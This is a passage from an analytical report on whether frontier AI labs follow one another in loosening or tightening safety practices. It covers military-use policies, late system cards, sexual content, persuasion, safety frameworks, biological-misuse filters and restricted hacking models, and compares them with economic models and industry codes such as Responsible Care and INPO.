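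A lab can also settle on a lenient reading of its own rules. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. OpenAI rated the model High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that its own safety framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The text gives some support to both readings. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI relaxed a safeguard on the day of a close release race, without mentioning any rival.

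### Military use

The labs' rules on military work have changed more than any others, and on paper they look like a clear case of following.

| Date | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | Removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Allows selected government agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors |
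| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic | Offers Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies with Palantir and Amazon |
| February 4, 2025 | Google | Drops its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance |

OpenAI moved first, and the others followed after about 24, 43 and 56 weeks. The Intercept noticed OpenAI's change two days after it happened. OpenAI said it wanted simpler rules and still banned the development of weapons. It also said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the security tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency.

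A lag of 24 weeks or more is far too long if the follower relaxed its safeguard to win back customers within the life of one model. But military contracts take longer to arrange than chatbot subscriptions, so a slow follower may not have lost much.

The change of US government explains only some of this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all changed their rules before Donald Trump won the election on November 5, 2024. Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir two days later, too soon to have negotiated it after the election. A more likely common shock is a memorandum that President Biden signed on October 24, 2024, which told national security agencies to make more use of the most advanced AI models. Meta and Anthropic made their November announcements within two weeks of it. Reuters had also just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, which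 gave Meta a further reason.

Google changed its rules two weeks after Trump took office. Its executives described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic, but by then Google was the only one of the three leading labs that still had a broad public pledge of this kind. Google also published the second version of its safety framework that day, according to Google DeepMind's list of framework versions. A lab can therefore relax one rule while it works on others, so it is misleading to call a whole company "more careful" or "less careful".

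By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Having four suppliers gave it bargaining power, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

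OpenAI accepted the general language about lawful use that Anthropic had rejected, but argued that its contract and technical controls ruled out the same two uses. Altman later conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording on surveillance. Whether OpenAI had weaker safeguards than Anthropic depends on how well its controls work, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic lost a customer for keeping a restriction, and OpenAI took the business the same day. This loss corresponds to the 4 that a lab loses by holding out in the earlier example.

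The pressure here came from the customer, and no lab had to lead. A single large buyer that asks every supplier for the same concession can produce the same pattern as price leadership. It can also do so faster than rivals copying one another, because it can make the concession a condition of its contracts.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three labs released important models or products without a system card.

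OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, on February 2 and published its system card 23 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a short model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card six weeks later.

Google said it had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the first version was experimental, and that it planned to publish one when the model became generally available. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need its own card because it was "not a frontier model." Both explanations depend on a definition that the lab chose for itself, and Google's was weak because many people were already using the model.

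If OpenAI led this relaxation, Google followed within eight weeks and xAI within 23. But a follower has no obvious reason to copy the leader, because customers don't choose a model for its lack of documentation. Launching before the document is ready may gain a lab a few weeks, whether or not its rivals do the same. xAI also had no established practice to relax, because it had not published a card for Grok 3.

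A common cause seems more likely. In its framework that April, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning had let it release better models more often than ever. Its competitors were also using similar methods and releasing models quickly, so safety staff at several labs had to write more reports in less time. A lab under that pressure could fall behind on its reports without knowing or caring that another had done the same.

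Anthropic still published its cards on launch day, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Opus 4 in May. OpenAI returned to same-day publication with GPT-5 in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4, which suggests that staff at competing labs still saw the card as a standard worth defending. The California rules of January 2026 required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. Late cards had spread to three labs in five months, but they did not become normal practice.

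### Sexual content and images of real people

xAI has repeatedly gone first in relaxing limits on images and sexual content. In August 2024 it gave Grok an image generator that readily produced pictures of politicians and celebrities. OpenAI loosened its own rules 32 weeks later, when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT and let users depict adult public figures unless those people opted out. OpenAI said that it wanted to move from blanket refusals to preventing specific harms. It did not cite Grok.

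In July 2025 xAI introduced a flirtatious animated companion, and in August a video tool with a "spicy" setting. The Verge found that the tool produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. That same month Altman said OpenAI had resisted things that would have increased use, such as putting a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. On October 14, three months after xAI's companion appeared, he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December.

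OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it was exploring whether to allow sexual content where age-appropriate, before Grok had any such features, although the timing of its later decision suggests that it was following xAI. Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, could now reduce those risks in other ways, and wanted to treat adults like adults. Competition from xAI may have affected when OpenAI acted more than whether it wanted to.

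Other companies did not follow OpenAI. Nine days after Altman's announcement, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said Microsoft would not build an erotic chatbot. Anthropic kept its ban on sexually explicit content, and Google did not offer a competing product. Anthropic had less to lose by refusing than a company that depends on consumers, because it sells mostly to businesses, which have little use for an erotic chatbot.

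OpenAI never matched xAI's release. It postponed the feature from December to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. By then the risks of going first were obvious. Around the New Year, users of X, xAI's social network, used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. In mid-January xAI stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

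The scandal may not have changed OpenAI's mind, since its plan concerned text for verified adults, a much milder product, and staff and investors had also raised doubts. But a slow rival can see what happens to the leader before committing itself, as followers do in barometric leadership, and in this case the result was bad. In the example, the harm was fixed at 1 and everyone knew it in advance. When labs are unsure how large the harm will be, a slow follower may never follow. The delay that makes a matching promise useless as a deterrent also gives rivals time to learn from the leader's mistake.

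### Persuasion

OpenAI relaxed another safeguard in the same revision that contained its competitor clause. Until April 2025, its framework covered persuasion as a severe risk, and OpenAI tested new models for their power to persuade people. The revision removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer triggered required safeguards before release. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would rely instead on its ban on political campaigning with its products and on investigations of misuse.

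Google DeepMind did the reverse five months later, although it could have used OpenAI's change as a reason to do less. On September 22, 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a capability that could call for special safeguards, and it kept that category in its April 2026 revision.

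## Why a firm would lead on safety

A lab that tightens a safeguard alone, like BP when it raised petrol prices first in Perth, puts itself at an immediate disadvantage and may gain only if others respond. It might do so anyway because customers and recruits reward stronger safeguards, because it hopes regulators will impose the same standard on its rivals, or because it wants to protect a reputation it shares with them.

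### Recruits and customers who reward the leader

The race to the top is the claim that one lab's visible good practice pushes its rivals to match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring at Anthropic, which has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and the media.

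For competition over staff to spread a safety practice, skilled people must care about the practice and be able to see it from outside the company. Enough of them must choose their employer because of it for a rival to notice the loss. The rival must also learn why it lost them, since it can't easily tell whether the cause was safety, pay or location. Amodei's request deals with this problem. Finally, the rival must prefer copying the practice to losing more people.

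Amodei has an interest in this account because it justifies his company's strategy, and he names neither the practices nor the companies involved. He also hears from people who took jobs at his company, and new employees have reason to give the chief executive a flattering explanation. A rival that becomes "much more interested" may change how it tests models, or only what it tells applicants.

A lab that asks rivals to copy its safety practices gives some evidence of sincerity by asking. A firm that only wanted to win recruits would keep quiet about what attracted them, because it loses its advantage once rivals copy the practice. For a leader that cares only about profit, the reward soon disappears if rivals copy quickly, and if they copy slowly, the leader keeps its reward but the standard spreads slowly. Such a lab would have to keep finding new practices to stay ahead.

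Amodei acknowledges that the pressure on rivals to follow a safety leader is strongest when it is also the leading company, but that such a company speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's success makes OpenAI cut its testing short, as in the earlier example of release timing, the strategy does net good only if whatever OpenAI copies from Anthropic prevents more harm than the lost weeks of testing would have. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but he doesn't make that comparison. The pressure on rivals was also too weak for Anthropic to keep its own promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, citing competition.

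If rewards drive leadership, labs should mostly copy practices that recruits and buyers can see, such as a published policy, and copy them soon after losing people or contracts for lacking them. Less visible practices, such as protection against model theft, should spread more slowly. A leader whose models fall behind should also lose influence over its rivals' safeguards.

### When rivals match and when they serve someone else

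A rival can respond to a stricter product by matching it or by selling to customers who don't want the stricter one. Suppose two labs share 100 customers, some of whom prefer a strict safeguard while the rest find it a nuisance. If one lab adopts the safeguard and the other matches it, the labs sell much the same product, split the customers evenly and compete hard on price. The second lab then earns 4 from each of its 50 customers and spends 1 per customer on the safeguard, leaving it with 150.

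If the second lab stays lax, it serves only the customers who dislike the safeguard, but it can charge them more because the products now differ. Suppose it earns 6 from each of them, and 60 of the 100 customers prefer the strict product. The lax lab then earns 240 from the other 40, compared with 150 if it matched, so it has no reason to match even though most customers want the safeguard. It gains from matching only if more than 75 customers want the safeguard. If matching also saves it 60 in hiring costs, that threshold falls to 65.

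Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, showed that whether a low-quality firm does better than its high-quality rival depends on how much customers value the basic product compared with what they will pay for quality. As customers value the basic product more, the low-quality firm first takes the larger market share and then earns the larger profit.

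A chatbot that writes good code is useful to its owner even if it would also help a stranger build a weapon, so many users would pay little for a safeguard against that. But a business does care whether an AI agent leaks its data or deletes its files. Labs are therefore likely to match each other on safeguards that protect the customer. When a safeguard mainly protects other people, some labs are likely to loosen it to win the customers that stricter labs leave unserved, as xAI did with its image tools.

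### Showing regulators that a rule is affordable

A leader that can't rely on customers to reward its safety standards may do better with a law requiring them. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out that a firm can profit from raising its competitors' costs, even if they stay in the market and its own costs rise too. It doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

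The earlier example of a dominant firm shows when leading on safety is profitable. At price p, customers bought 120 − 2p units and small firms supplied p of them. The large firm charged 20 and sold 60. Suppose a standard adds 6 to the small firms' cost per unit, so they supply p − 6. The large firm can then sell the same 60 units at 22 instead of 20, so it gains if the standard adds less than 2 to its own cost per unit, a third of what it adds for the small firms. If the standard costs the large firm nothing, its best price is 21 and its profit rises from 1,200 to 1,323. Customers pay more, so the standard benefits society only if it prevents enough harm.

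The regulator may hesitate because it doesn't know what the standard would cost. The leader can say the standard is affordable, but a firm that would profit from the rule would say so whether or not it was true, so the statement alone isn't credible. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how the leader can make it credible by adopting the standard before anyone requires it to.

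Suppose two firms each choose how much to sell, and the price is 120 minus their combined sales. A safeguard costs the leader either 6 or 15 per unit, and it always costs the rival 18 more than the leader. Both firms know which it is, but the regulator doesn't. Without the safeguard, neither firm has any running costs. These are the leader's yearly profits:

| | Safeguard costs the leader 6 | Safeguard costs the leader 15 |
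|---|---|---|
| Neither firm uses it | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Only the leader uses it | 1,296 | 900 |
| A rule makes both use it | 1,936 | 1,681 |

The leader prefers the rule in both columns because it gains more from the burden on its rival than it loses to its own extra cost. In the cheap case, using the safeguard alone for a year costs the leader 304, and the rule then brings it an extra 336 every year. In the expensive case, using it alone for a year costs 700, and the rule brings only 81 a year. If the leader expects a rule to last five years, it will go first only when the safeguard is cheap. A regulator that sees it go first can therefore conclude that the rule is affordable.

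If the leader expects the rule to last 20 years, being the first to adopt even an expensive safeguard can be profitable. Denicolò shows that regulators may then impose a rule that costs society more than it is worth. The argument also assumes that the regulator would not have acted otherwise and wants the rule only if it is cheap. Denicolò calls these conditions restrictive and presents signalling as one explanation among several.

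In two of Denicolò's cases, a firm supported stricter rules that it stood to benefit from. When California tightened its petrol rules in 1992, the oil companies' association objected strongly, but the largest firm, Arco, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and had asked the state to base the standard on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s DuPont broke with an alliance of companies that made CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits on them. It held patents on the substitutes and gained considerable market power when the limits came. The companies' profits don't show that the rules were bad, since people benefit from cleaner air and a thicker ozone layer whatever the firms' motives.

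The cost of a safeguard probably differs less among the three leading AI labs than it did between DuPont and its rivals. The gap is larger between those labs and small developers. A required test that costs $20 million would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million a quarter. A duty to monitor how people use a model would be even harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they can't see what users do with a downloaded copy. However, a rule that didn't apply to developers abroad would put the leader at a disadvantage against them.

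A lab might adopt a safeguard either to signal or to prevent regulation. If it wanted to signal, it would show what the safeguard costs and then ask for a similar law, whereas a lab trying to prevent regulation would oppose that law. Amodei's November essay, which pairs legislative proposals with voluntary steps towards them, fits signalling better, but it fits sincere concern equally well, because a lab that thought the measures necessary would do the same. A lab's support for a rule would be more convincing if the rule cost that lab more than it cost its rivals.

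### How an early commitment can weaken the rule

A leader's early move can also lead regulators to set a weaker standard. In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) modelled two firms that sell products of different quality. In their model, if the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets a minimum standard, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and society is worse off.

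An earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), helps explain why the leader would want this. Without the early commitment, a minimum standard leads both firms to raise quality, cut prices and sell more. Society gains, but the firms earn less because their products become more alike and they compete harder on price. Once the leader has fixed its quality, a strict standard can improve only the worse product, which is probably why the regulator settles for a weaker one.

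In Denicolò's examples, both firms sell the same product, and the leader gains because a rule raises the rival's costs. In Lutz and colleagues' model, the leader charges more because its product is better, and it loses when a rule makes the rival's product similar. A lab that attracts customers and staff through its reputation for safety resembles this second leader, so the labs that profit most from a race to the top may have the least commercial reason to want a strict law.

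A minimum standard can even cause the leader to lower its quality. In *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, Farzin and Akao (2013) found that a standard's effects depend on how similar the products are, how much the firms' costs of providing quality differ, and how the firms divide the market. In their model, a standard of intermediate strictness always causes the firm with lower costs to reduce its quality, and can benefit the other firm by forcing it to improve.

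If labs use early commitments to weaken regulation, the commitments should come after lawmakers decide to regulate but before officials settle the details, and the final rules should require little more than the labs already do. This is why Lutz and colleagues warn about long delays between those two stages. When California began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks in January 2026, the three leading labs had already published theirs. That timing fits both theories. The labs may have shown California that the rule was practical, or they may have persuaded the state to require no more, and nobody can observe the rule it would otherwise have written.

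### A code to protect a shared reputation

An accident at one firm can hurt its competitors. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. Where outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, every firm has a reason to want the careless ones to improve, and a joint code is one way to achieve that. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or government considers untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

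The main objection is that each firm benefits from the others' care even if it takes none itself. A firm can sign the code and share in the better reputation while avoiding the expense of complying. A careless firm may be especially keen to sign, because membership makes it look as careful as the other members.

Chemical companies provide the best evidence on why a firm would lead on safety. Their main US trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and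 in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code made plants cleaner. They used US government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual releases were above or below the prediction. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

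Large firms and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as expected if they had the most reputation to lose. But firms whose plants were dirtier than others of their kind were also more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so their results are better evidence that the code failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 it was non-members whose improvement sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to firms that hadn't joined.

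Firms that expected to have trouble cutting pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using data on a firm's other plants, which influenced whether the firm joined but shouldn't have directly affected pollution at the plant being studied. They too found no reduction across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of the analysis, pollution at members' plants rose 7 to 9% relative to comparable plants, after adjusting for toxicity and size.

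For accidents, however, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Another method put the figure at only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but both methods found a reduction. Firms protecting a shared reputation would plausibly put preventing accidents ahead of cutting pollution, because an explosion makes the news and routine pollution usually doesn't.

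Barnett and King also found that one firm's accidents harmed other chemical firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the code began. The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though members did not reduce their pollution any faster. A similar code among AI labs would probably do most to address failures that publicly embarrass the whole industry, and least to address risks that outsiders can't see, such as weak security around an unreleased model.

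### How nuclear operators made a code work

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman said that each operator was "a hostage of each other". INPO doesn't rely on its members to grade themselves. In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

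| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | All 26 utilities with reactors |
| Who checks | Each firm checks itself | About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | The chief executives of all the utilities, in a private meeting |
| What follows a bad result | Offers of help | Questions from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums and sometimes a report to the regulator |

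INPO showed its strength at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 onwards, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO's warnings prompted the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut the plant down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made nuclear plants safer, though it noted the objection that the industry pays for its own inspections. It also warned against leaving safety oversight to an organization that lobbies. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied and set safety standards, and an industry representative said its standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

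Outside checks alone may not be enough to improve safety. Responsible Care required independent certification from 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to a regulator that could punish firms for ignoring INPO's advice, and partly to regulation that limited competition between the utilities.

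Like the nuclear operators, AI labs are few and share a reputation. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, could do some of what INPO's inspectors do. But the labs compete much harder than the utilities did, and they would be reluctant to let a rival's staff examine an unreleased model. The US government can act against a single model, as it did against Fable 5 in June 2026, but it doesn't license AI labs as it licenses reactors. If the nuclear case is a guide, a joint code would most likely follow a serious accident that the public blamed on AI in general, and labs would comply reliably only if breaking the code had consequences.

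Newcomers may also refuse to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that every US utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to INPO, but several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit fully. AI has many more newcomers than nuclear power, and some of them publish open-weight models.

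## Which safety practices have spread from one lab to others

Four safety practices have spread far enough among labs to compare explanations for their adoption: safety frameworks, protections against biological misuse, limits on models that are good at hacking, and public reports on a model's risks. If labs copy each other's practices to keep staff and customers, visible practices should spread most easily. But two labs can also adopt the same safeguard because their models became dangerous at about the same time, because a law required it, or because it made good advertising.

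### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a race to the top, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework 13 weeks after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published its own after 34 weeks.

OpenAI may well have copied the basic design of its framework from Anthropic, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. METR, the evaluation group, had proposed such policies earlier in 2023 and had worked with both labs. The British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and OpenAI announced the week before the summit that it was writing a framework.

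Several other companies published safety frameworks only when they faced a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more made the promise later. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit and more than 16 months after Anthropic. Anthropic's example influenced the content of their frameworks, but they probably published when they did because of the deadline.

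METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published by that December.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Protections on released models, some form of accountability, a process for updates | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds, a schedule for tests, conditions for halting a release | 9 |
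| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Promises to halt development, which could hurt a company most, were among the least widely copied elements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 included all nine elements in their safety frameworks. Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells to businesses, included only four and focused on harms such as malware and discriminatory output. Its framework seems meant more to reassure buyers than to copy Anthropic's.

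No law required these companies to have a framework before August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, so legal duty can't explain the early ones. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Brookings, a think tank, estimates that it covers five to eight companies. Lawmakers seem to have followed the labs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by CSIS, another think tank, finds that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

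California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with whatever framework it publishes, which gives labs a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and kept its more ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where they may be harder for the state to enforce.

By June 2026, five of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published safety frameworks. The French developer Mistral had signed the Seoul promise to publish one but still had none 16 months after the deadline. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had none either. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but a panel of seven outside experts gives the grades.

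The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". Williams and Freund had warned in March that other labs might use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse. Meta revised its framework six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, and Google DeepMind did so a week later, so they may have been following Anthropic. But both may have started drafting before the rewrite, and OpenAI had made its requirements adjustable ten months before it.

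### Protections against biological misuse

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers, blocked material that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that Anthropic also limited outbound traffic from its systems. A frontier model is a very large file, so this limit makes stealing it slower and easier to notice.

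Anthropic's policy required these protections unless it could show that a model was well below the danger threshold. It could no longer show this for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed the protections.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, on July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as High in biological and chemical capability, for reasons close to Anthropic's. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it chose to be cautious. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, ten weeks after Opus 4. Google's model card reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with biological and chemical weapons.

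The three labs had probably reached similar capabilities at about the same time. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April, five weeks before Anthropic's launch, it added a monitor to o3 to block dangerous biological requests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic also started early, beginning work on the new standard when its best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't require it.

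Imitation may have mattered more for labs' public admissions of risk than for the safeguards themselves. The first lab to announce that its model might help someone build a weapon risks alarming customers and lawmakers, while a lab that follows risks less because such an announcement is no longer unusual. This is plausible, but no public document shows that OpenAI or Google reasoned this way.

The EU's rules may also have contributed, since they took effect the day after Google's release and the labs had known the date for a year. Advertising is a weaker explanation. A warning about a model's dangers suggests that the model is powerful, but the accompanying filters also turn away some legitimate biologists.

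Protection against theft is much harder for outsiders to compare than the filters are. Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's framework also requires security controls at the High level, but nobody outside the companies can tell whose are stronger. The filters reached three labs in ten weeks, but there is too little evidence to judge whether comparable protection against theft spread with them.

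OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept stricter safeguards for models that could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI treated its main GPT-5 reasoning model as High capability in biology in August 2025, and a year later it rated an updated GPT-5.6 High in both biology and hacking. Anthropic's rewritten policy keeps ASL-3 protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a lengthy trial in a real laboratory to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

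### Limits on models that can hack

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix such flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40, while The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* put it at 11, perhaps counting only the founding partners.

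A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, also for vetted users. This restriction differed from Anthropic's, although Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026) presented it as imitation. Anthropic was keeping a model from the public, which is the equivalent of a price rise. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people, and it was giving them more than they had before, because GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of a model already on sale that had been changed to refuse fewer requests about security work.

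OpenAI had also started its programme for verifying such users earlier in 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI could have brought an announcement forward in one week, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new version of a model in that time. OpenAI therefore has a fair claim to have led on verified access, while Anthropic led on withholding a model altogether.

There is too little public evidence to say whether Mythos changed Google's rules on access. Google had already offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations in April 2025, a year before Mythos. But it presented the model as a research tool and did not describe it as too dangerous to release.

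| Date in 2026 | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Withholds Mythos Preview from the public |
| April 14 | OpenAI | Offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards |
| September 3 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards |
| October 23 | Moonshot | Releases Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training |

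Anthropic withheld this class of model from the public for nine weeks. It launched Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released Astra to the public 12 weeks after the Fable 5 launch. OpenAI had judged that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also continued its separate line of security models, announcing GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. Both labs thus ended up with a guarded model for the public and another for security work.

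OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards once Astra reached the Critical level, so Astra's growing abilities can explain much of this. Government pressure is another likely cause. After the US government had Fable 5 suspended in June, similar restrictions applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. By September, a lab that released a strong hacking model carelessly could expect to lose the right to sell it.

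Advertising probably played some part too. Calling the product "too dangerous to release" was memorable and gave large companies a reason to seek early access. But Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales when a lead lasted only about three months, which is a large loss to accept for publicity.

Moonshot could not copy either lab's method because its models are open-weight, so it can neither check users nor keep a filter in place. It had to change the model itself. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

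That cut lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the last one. Someone with the weights might also be able to train the missing skill back in. And the cut offers no protection against Z.ai's GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that broke into Firefox in the test described earlier.

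Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model 28 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI had set a closer precedent in August 2025, when it filtered material on biological and other weapons from the training data of its own open-weight models. Moonshot may also have been responding to growing fears that autonomous AI could accelerate hacking, which *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) gives as context for the decision.

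Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the cut frank and unusual for a model launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check its numbers before it published the weights. Outsiders can now test the released model, but not the version from before the cut, which scored 90.5%. Moonshot also gained some publicity from that score, because it showed customers how capable the earlier version was.

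### System cards and risk reports

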